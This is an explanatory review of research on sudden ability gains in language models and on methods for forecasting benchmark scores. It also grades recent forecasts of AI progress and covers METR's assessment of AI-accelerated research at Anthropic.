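The model's attention heads provide better evidence of a real change. When the model processes a token, each head assigns weights to the tokens so far, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. In the copying task, two heads went from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on a few tokens, a pattern that Baherwani and colleagues call sparse. One head came to attend to the previous token, and the other to the token that the model had to copy.

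To test whether the new attention patterns caused the improvement, the researchers took the last snapshot before the ability appeared and replaced its attention patterns with those from the first snapshot after, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They first replaced the pattern in each head separately and picked the 16 heads where this changed the probability of the right token most. Replacing the patterns in those 16 together recovered most of the improvement. The method also worked on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

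This intervention shows that the new patterns were enough to produce most of the ability in an otherwise unchanged model, but it doesn't show why the patterns formed when they did. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to test them, which favours a positive result. As a partial check, they compared the heads that mattered for different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. Of the heads they picked for either of two prompts, an average of 23% were picked for both, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

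A second intervention, on an artificial task, tests what causes the delay. Each answer is a row of output bits, and each output bit depends on 3 of 16 input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and a network that has found only two of the right ones can still do no better than guess, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. Its loss therefore doesn't improve. In the experiment, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time the network found the right inputs for another output bit.

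Baherwani and colleagues then changed the training so that every head favoured the right inputs, and the long flat stretches disappeared. In a harder version, where each output depended on 8 of the 16 inputs, ordinary networks made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while networks with this help learned the task in under 1,000. This is strong evidence that the delay came from finding the pattern, at least in a task where the researchers knew the right pattern in advance.

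Networks with more heads did better on this task. The researchers suspect that each head searches independently, so more heads mean a better chance that one of them finds the pattern. This could explain how sudden learning in single runs produces a smooth rise in the chance of success as models grow. Suppose models learn a pattern all at once, and a small model has a 0.5% chance of finding it in any 1,000 steps. Over 143,000 steps, the small model has about a 51% chance of succeeding. A larger model with a 1% chance per 1,000 steps would have a 76% chance overall, and one with a 2% chance would have a 94% chance.

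### A threshold in the loss

If an ability depends on how much a model has learned, the model's loss may predict that ability better than its size does. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested each model at several points in training on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

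On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. The climb was gradual, so this is evidence of a threshold more than of a sudden jump. The 2.2 figure applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

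More training data also lowers the loss, so a small model can cross such a threshold if it trains for long enough. Du and colleagues cite LLaMA, which outscored GPT-3 on MMLU even though it had 13 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and used less training compute.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the threshold came from all-or-nothing scoring. On both sets of exam questions, the average probability assigned to the right answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score, here the sum of squared errors over all four options, improved before the threshold. But a Brier score can improve just because a model becomes less overconfident, so they count only improvement below 0.75, the score for uniform guessing (25% on each option). They suspect that falling overconfidence also explains the smooth Brier-score curves in the mirage paper, since by their calculation only the largest model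 in that paper beat this baseline.

The Brier score baseline isn't a clean test by itself. A model that puts 100% on one option each time and is right 40% of the time clearly does better than guessing, yet its Brier score is 1.2. The case for a threshold is stronger because accuracy and the probability assigned to the right answer were also at the level of guessing. Still, a flat average doesn't prove that nothing was changing, because Wu and Lo found that opposite trends on easy and hard MMLU questions can cancel out.

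### When learning something new isn't worth the space

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why thresholds might exist in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on the mixture. Small models recalled almost none of the facts. Above a certain size, accuracy rose rapidly to more than 60%. This size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the mixture.

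The share of biographies in the training text also had a threshold. A model with 70 million parameters had an accuracy below 1% when biographies made up 25% of the text, 7% at a share of 30%, and 58% at 45%. Three random seeds gave similar results, so this threshold wasn't due to luck. More training didn't help much, and at a share of 20% the model still knew almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The thresholds also appeared in the validation loss, the loss on data set aside for testing.

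The explanation is that a model has limited room and does best by storing whatever reduces its overall loss most. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the text, and p is how often each fact comes up within them. Storing one more bit of information about the facts then reduces the loss by r × p. If the loss on web text follows a scaling law with exponent a, and M is the model's capacity, the facts are worth storing only when

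r × p > (1 − r) × k × M^(−a − 1)

where k is a constant. The right-hand side is the benefit of storing one more bit about web text. It shrinks as M grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. Below the threshold, all the capacity goes to web text. Above it, the next bit of capacity is better spent on biographies, so the model starts to learn them in bulk.

The formula also predicts how rare a fact can be before a model fails to learn it. Based on the measured scaling law for web text, a model with ten times the capacity should learn facts about 19 times rarer. In the experiment, the figure was about 14. Gu and colleagues also removed some of the biographies so that the rest came up more often. For a model with 410 million parameters, accuracy rose from near zero to 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but stayed near zero when they kept 62.5%. The theory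 assumes that training makes the best possible use of a model's capacity, which real training may not do, but it correctly predicted that removing biographies could raise accuracy.

The thresholds appeared when models learned to calculate the slope between two points, as well as when they memorised facts. In the slope task, a model got 60% of test problems right after seeing less than 5% of all possible problems. However, Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be harder to see in real training data, because it contains many kinds of knowledge, each with its own threshold.

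### Gradual curves across thousands of models

The largest survey of existing models found no sharp change in scores with model size on any of its 12 benchmarks. Sun and Wang (2025), whose study Berti and colleagues describe, analysed 1,186 models from a public leaderboard on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Scores followed continuous curves, some of them wavy, and levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

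This is good evidence against one critical size at which all models gain an ability, but much weaker evidence against sudden jumps in individual models. In the table of invented scores, the average rises smoothly from 6% to 95%, yet no run at 4 million parameters scores near the average of 38% for that size. The models on a leaderboard also differ in training data and post-training, which would spread their jumps over a wider range of sizes. Du and colleagues' results suggest that size is a poor choice for the horizontal axis, since a small model with a lot of training can outperform a larger one with little.

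Sun and Wang used generalised additive models, which fit smooth curves to the data and so tend to round off any sharp step. To find out whether single runs jump, one would have to check whether the scores of models of the same size, trained in the same way, form one cluster or two.

### How much of this counts as emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that a jump in performance is not enough to show emergence, even if it appears under every metric. A computer program may work only once its last piece is in place, so its performance jumps, but nobody would call this emergence. They reserve the word for cases where a system reorganises itself so that a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without tracking each molecule. For a language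 model, the equivalent would be a compact internal mechanism that explains an ability without reference to the individual parameters.

They set a higher bar for language models than for water because training adjusts every parameter to fit a huge amount of human writing, so an impressive ability might just reflect what was in the text. One of their candidates is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal picture of the board. But they think the evidence that the network used this picture is weak, and another study described the network as a large collection of rules of thumb.

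The attention study comes closest to meeting their demand. Baherwani and colleagues identified specific patterns, saw them form as the ability appeared, and produced most of the ability by transplanting them. But the patterns were spread over many heads, the important heads differed from prompt to prompt, and the ability still depended on the rest of the network, so the study doesn't provide a simple description that makes the parameters irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues and Du and colleagues measured only scores and losses. Gu and colleagues have a theory of what the network stores, but they inferred it from the network's answers. The jumps are still real for someone who wants to know what the next model will be able to do.

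### Small models and single runs

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those people use today. The Pythia models in the attention study had at most 410 million parameters, and the abilities were simple. Gu and colleagues repeated their test of the biography share on models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but with much shorter training and far fewer biographies. Du and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, but they didn't repeat its training with different seeds.

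The main obstacle to doing so is computing time. The 32-billion-parameter model took 20 days to train on 2,048 processors, so 80 runs would take more than four years on the same processors. Luck may matter less for a given ability as models grow, since every Pythia run with at least 160 million parameters learned the copying task. A much larger model might still depend on luck for harder abilities that it is only just able to learn, but no experiment here tested that.

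## Can a benchmark score be predicted before a model is trained?

To estimate how good a model will be before spending millions of dollars training it, developers usually train much smaller models and extrapolate. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, forecasting its average pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, across a thousandfold gap in compute. As Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, results on individual problems could get worse as models grew, even though the average followed a smooth trend.

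### From scale to loss, and from loss to score

The two-step method first predicts a large model's loss, then converts that loss into a score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on two models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. They extrapolated from 16 small models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets combined. The targets took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the small model that used the most.

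The first step uses a scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data:

task loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that Bhagia and colleagues fitted separately for each benchmark. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. "Task loss" here means the loss on the text of the benchmark's right answers, divided by the length of that text in bytes.

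The second step is an S-curve:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (task loss − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain above b, L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half that gain, and k sets how steep the curve is.

Take a four-option benchmark with invented constants: E = 0.5, A = 60, B = 110, and both exponents 0.25. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 0.19 + 0.11 + 0.5 = 0.80. With b = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 0.8 and k = 15, the second formula turns this into a score of 62.5%. If the model's real loss comes out 5% higher, at 0.84, it will score only 51.6%. The same 5% error matters much less elsewhere on the curve:

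| Predicted loss | Predicted score | Score if the real loss is 5% higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.20 | 25.2% | 25.1% |
| 1.00 | 28.6% | 26.7% |
| 0.80 | 62.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.60 | 96.4% | 94.6% |

An error of this size is realistic. Bhagia and colleagues' loss forecasts were off by an average of 5.2% for the smaller target model and 6.6% for the larger. For the larger model, their forecasts for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, were off by 9% for loss and about 18% for score. For CommonsenseQA, they were off by 19% for loss but only 5% for score. The curve may have been flatter there, or the errors in the two steps may have partly cancelled.

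The score forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks, including MMLU, and off by about 4 points on average across all eight. Bhagia and colleagues left out two other benchmarks because their results were too noisy. They also chose a format that suits small models, in which the model's answer is the option whose text has the lowest loss. When models have to pick a letter from A to D instead, they show no ability until they have several billion parameters, so the small models' results would have been no use for forecasting.

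### Why the wrong options matter

A year after the mirage paper, its three researchers and several others studied why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from loss to accuracy for each question, across five families of models. The testing software divides the correct option's probability by the total probability of all the options before checking which option has the highest probability.

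On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was divided by the total probability of all the answer choices, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy correlated with compute even more weakly.

Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4, which is a loss of 0.92. It gets the question right if it gives each of the three wrong options 0.2, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.5, and the loss is the same in both cases. A forecaster therefore also needs to know how much probability the model will give each wrong option. In the data, larger models tended to give more probability to right and wrong options alike, but for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

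Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this variation doesn't cancel out over thousands of questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to beating the right answer. But they measured correlations on single questions and didn't test forecasts for a whole benchmark. Bhagia and colleagues forecast MMLU scores to within 2 points using only the loss on right answers. When they tried a loss that took the wrong answers into account, their relative error on MMLU rose from about 1% to about 20%. The wrong options are a good explanation for erratic results on single questions, but they don't make every benchmark average unpredictable.

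### Other ways to extrapolate

If errors in the loss grow when they pass through the S-curve, a forecaster could skip the loss altogether. Krajewski and colleagues rescaled scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, then related them directly to training compute, C:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

If the rescaled score is 50% at one budget and 60% with ten times the compute, this formula predicts 69% with a hundred times and 76% with a thousand times. It assumes the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed.

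Training even a series of small models is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used existing ones in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard benchmarks and found that three combinations of those scores accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80%, and within each family of models it rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted an S-curve to predict scores on a harder task from the three combinations. To forecast that score for a model that doesn't exist yet, one must first predict its standard benchmark scores from its compute and family.

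In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for a better signal than loss on ordinary text. They have a model read expert solutions and measure how well it predicts each token, since a model that can't solve a problem may still recognise a sensible next step. One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely guesses. They pick whichever of 80 such measures works best on early results.

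In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate an upper bound on benchmark scores instead of a single score. To allow for differences in post-training, they fit an S-curve that 98% of models should score below at each level of compute.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Test | Measured error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-step (Bhagia and colleagues) | Parameters, training tokens, losses and scores of 16 small models | Score of a larger model | 80 to 200 times the compute | About 4 points on average over 8 benchmarks |
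| Direct (Krajewski and colleagues) | Compute and scores of smaller models | Score of a larger model | Up to 6.7 times the compute | About 2 points on average over 12 benchmarks |
| Observational (Ruan and colleagues) | Standard benchmark scores of 47 weaker models | Scores on harder tasks | 30 stronger models, then 20 released later | Much lower squared error than forecasts from compute |
| Proxy (Patel and colleagues) | Early snapshots of a model reading expert solutions | The same model's final score | 18 times the training steps | 2.4 points on average over 10 benchmarks, against 5.9 using loss and 5.5 using compute |
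| Upper bound (Zhang and colleagues) | Base-model compute and scores of thousands of post-trained models | Score that 98% of models should fall below | Models from the next few months, at similar compute | On 4 of 6 benchmarks, the share below was within 2 points of 98% |

The errors in the table don't show which method is best, because some tests were much harder than others. Krajewski and colleagues also ran the two-step method on their own models, and it was off by 4.4 to 4.7 points, while the direct formula was off by 1.5. They attribute this to errors in the first step that grow in the second. Bhagia and colleagues found the two-step method more accurate, and their one-step forecast missed by more than 30 points.

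Both results could be right. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated much further and used a different one-step formula. Their 7-billion-parameter target model was trained on almost 600 tokens per parameter, while Krajewski and colleagues mostly used 20. Krajewski and colleagues also dropped every run that scored within 5 points of chance before fitting. A direct formula is probably the better choice for a modest jump in compute with the same training recipe, but nobody has shown that it works as well over a 200-fold jump.

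Ruan and colleagues guarded best against a formula that fits only past results. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against new models, including one with 405 billion parameters. They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on two benchmarks of multi-step agent tasks.

The proxy results are less consistent than their average suggests. The proxy forecast was the closest of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. The test also followed a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, so it shows that early snapshots can predict the end of a run, which is easier than predicting the scores of a larger model. The proxies did better at ranking models. Their rankings of 18 models across six difficult benchmarks had a correlation of 0.81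 with the real rankings, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss on web text.

The test that the upper bound passed was fairly easy, since even a flat line, which doesn't depend on compute, missed the intended 98% by an average of only 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated bound on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. Better post-training explains at least part of this rise, though some may come from training on similar problems. Either way, a forecast based on compute goes out of date when training methods improve.

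### How often scores follow a smooth trend

All these formulas assume a regular trend to extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 benchmarks from an earlier study by the shape of their curves. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

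The trend also depended on seemingly minor details. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on the RedPajama text collection did better on CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, than models with the same loss trained on another collection, C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models did better at the same loss. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options.

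The 39% figure counts only curves that fit one simple formula, so it probably understates how many benchmarks are predictable. It treats a sudden rise as a failure, although the two-step method allows for one by using an S-curve. A trend can also be missing because the models were too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study but did in another with a wider range of losses. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses public training runs instead of a fixed formula to learn how scores tend to develop, but it still describes predicting task scores reliably as a challenge.

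Some of the irregularity may come from badly tuned small models. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each model size, on models with as few as 4 million parameters. With 4 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law for loss. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

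Better tuning helps with the first step of a forecast, but the 2026 study found that extrapolating loss a long way still magnifies small errors. It therefore recommends using small models mainly to compare designs. Loss is a good guide to ability when the training data stays the same, as in Du and colleagues' tests, so a developer can choose the design with the lower loss without knowing its benchmark score in advance.

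Average scores over many benchmarks are easier to predict than scores on single benchmarks. The study that produced the data on 46 benchmarks, which Schaeffer and colleagues cite, found a clearer trend after combining dozens of them. Irregularities in one benchmark can offset those in another. But a good forecast of the average may hide a bad forecast of the ability that a developer or regulator cares about most.

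### When small models can only guess

Apart from such averages, the successful forecasts were mostly for benchmarks on which some of the smaller models already scored above chance. Without any such models, the data barely constrain an S-curve fit. In the worked example, moving the curve's midpoint from a loss of 0.8 to 0.7 changes the predicted score at a loss of 1.2 from 25.2% to 25.0%. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it couldn't detect that difference. But the same move lowers the predicted score at a loss of 0.8 from 62.5% to 39%.

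Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to get information from models that do not yet show an ability. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. More examples raise this threshold further. The researchers fine-tuned snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, fitted a curve to the thresholds, and extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to predict the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

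The prediction was within 0.1 of the real loss threshold on all four benchmarks tested. It worked up to 4.3 times ahead in compute for MMLU and 3.9 times for GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, but only about twice ahead for the other two. An error of 0.1 is substantial over such distances, since by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, lowering a loss of 2.0 by that much takes about twice as many parameters. The method predicts when scores will begin to rise, but not how high they will go. For APPS, a harder programming benchmark, it predicted that Llama 2 models would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters. The researchers couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion.

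The most recent method makes the test easier instead of training the model for it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives models part of a worked solution, either the beginning or the whole text with random words hidden. On GSM8K, one family of models scored near zero without hints until about 10²² operations of training compute. With half the solution's words visible, models with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

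More help had much the same effect as more compute, so one S-curve could describe both:

score = S-curve of (β₁ × log compute + β₂ × amount of help + β₃)

The researchers fit the three β constants on small models given varying amounts of help, then set the help to zero to forecast a large model's ordinary score. In one version, the help came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each word of the answer. The researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score of one trained with 10²³. That model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 points, while a standard fit to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across the model families they tested, on GSM8K and two much harder benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

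This is a large improvement since 2024, and near-zero scores in small models no longer rule out a useful forecast. The evidence is weaker for tasks that every existing model fails. The main results leave out families in which even the largest model scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would wrongly predict success. The hints also have to come from a worked solution or a stronger model, and an unsolved problem may have neither.

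## Has recent progress surprised forecasters, and was scale the cause?

Extrapolating from small models works best when the forecaster knows how much compute the next model will get and roughly how its developers will train it. Forecasting the best score in the world a year ahead requires guessing both. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded 18 months of such forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts came closer. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly. Todd estimates that things they promised in six months mostly took six to 18 months.

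Some forecasters expected too much. In 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked it against events. The table combines forecasts from their review and Todd's.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Todd | FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
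| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI 2027 | Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
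| Respondents to a 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified | 88% at the end of 2025 | 81% |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most. Todd joined the forecasting panel in August 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best models' scores rose from about 10% at the start of that year to about 25% by October. A score of 32% at the end of 2026 would therefore have meant a sharp slowdown.

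Todd gives two reasons for guessing too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed midway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though on a logarithmic curve it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. The S-curves that researchers fit to scores behave similarly near the bottom.

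The misses in the table are not independent. If one change in training made models better at both mathematics and programming, a forecaster who didn't foresee it would miss on both benchmarks. The record is therefore only weak evidence that forecasters will always underestimate progress, though it is good evidence that they did in this period.

### Forecasts that went wrong the other way

On 14 January 2026, when the best model's time horizon on software tasks was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

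Cotra acknowledged that the measurement that prompted this was very noisy. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and only 19 of the test's software tasks would take a person more than eight hours. In November, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but on this evidence the January forecast looks better than the one that replaced it.

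Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario predicted faster gains in programming scores and slower revenue growth than actually occurred. Respondents to the 2025 survey made the same two errors, underestimating AI companies' revenue by about half.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows optimists doing much worse. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, the only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent public predictions, so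 its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. But the failed predictions were mostly about what AI would do in the world, while the forecasts that proved too low were mostly about benchmarks and revenue. Todd adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Problems with no answer to leak

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each Millennium Prize problem since 2000. Todd estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by December 2027, partly because FrontierMath problems have known answers and Todd expected coming up with new ideas to be much harder.

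On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. The proof shows that under a smooth outside force, the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time, so the flow does not always stay smooth. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem* describes the flow as a vortex that spirals in towards a point and stretches along its axis, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite.

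A score on FrontierMath could be too high because the answers were in the training data, the answer key is wrong, or a model guessed the final number. None of these could produce a proof that nobody had found before. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI also had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

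OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is evidence against another explanation, that the model repeated what experts already believed. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers the way schools teach it takes about n³ operations. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. A model that had only absorbed the literature would have been more likely to produce that answer. Instead, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published a method in October with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which other researchers have since proved independently. In November it published an AI-generated proof that no method can do better.

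The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes matters because an idea could leak even though no answer could. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises the dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, and they had a breakthrough on 15 August. They had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says it started its attempt on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI's approach was similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again whether it had trained on their sessions.

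According to Live Science, OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Outsiders can't check this without the training data. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but it can't show where the central idea came from. The dispute weakens the evidence of the model's ability, but that evidence is still strong because turning an idea into a complete proof of this kind is itself very difficult.

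An announcement of a proof also usually leaves out failed attempts, which a benchmark score includes. OpenAI ran its system on all six open Millennium problems and a few others, and that day it announced a solution to one. About 10,000 agents worked on that problem, Navier–Stokes, and the solution came after 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of combined running time, so the result is a poor guide to how one model does on one question.

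Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, because software such as Lean can reject a wrong proof. Legal arguments and business plans have no equivalent check, so if a system produces thousands of them, someone still has to find the good one.

### What drove the gains

Developers can improve a model with a larger initial training run, more reinforcement learning afterwards, better training data, more computation per answer, or a better scaffold. Reinforcement learning also uses training compute, so it can be a form of scaling, but the scaling laws discussed so far describe only the initial text-prediction stage.

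Larger training runs probably weren't the main cause of the gains in 2025. In October of that year, Bengio and colleagues, who worked on the International AI Safety Report, wrote that the year's improvements had mostly come without larger training runs. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. They were very unsure, because companies disclose so little about their compute.

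The effects of reinforcement learning and longer computation are harder to separate. Reasoning models had more reinforcement learning than earlier models and also wrote out more steps before answering, so comparing the two groups can't show how much each change contributed. Epoch AI found that reasoning models started above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast, though one of the indexes it examined showed no acceleration.

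Reinforcement learning could also have produced a temporary boost. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on text prediction and 1 on reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by ten raises total compute by only 9%. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total by 82%, and a third time by 450%. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted in early 2026 that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending.

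The clearest evidence on the role of data comes from small experiments. Using invented biographies, Gu and colleagues showed that changing the training mixture can produce an ability without a larger model. They did not show how much improvements in data contributed to the leading models, whose developers keep their training data secret.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that recent advances probably owe a lot to scaffolds, which are code interpreters, verification and other tools around the model. The Navier–Stokes effort fits this view to some extent, since its agents ran code and worked in large teams. But Marcus doesn't measure how much the tools contributed, and their contribution is hard to separate from the model's because developers also train models to use the tools. Todd thinks larger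 initial runs, reinforcement learning, longer computation and scaffolds have all kept contributing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR, an outside group, look for the causes using the company's own data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied internal benchmark scores, compute figures and research records, and interviewed about 15 staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

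METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before. After weighing the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

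METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still be responsible for a large part of each year's progress, but if it grows at the same rate every year, it doesn't explain why progress sped up.

METR instead thinks that most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work, mainly as an assistant. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts this share at about 80%, with great uncertainty. If this means 80% of the increase from the old speed to twice that speed, Anthropic would still have reached about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

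Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

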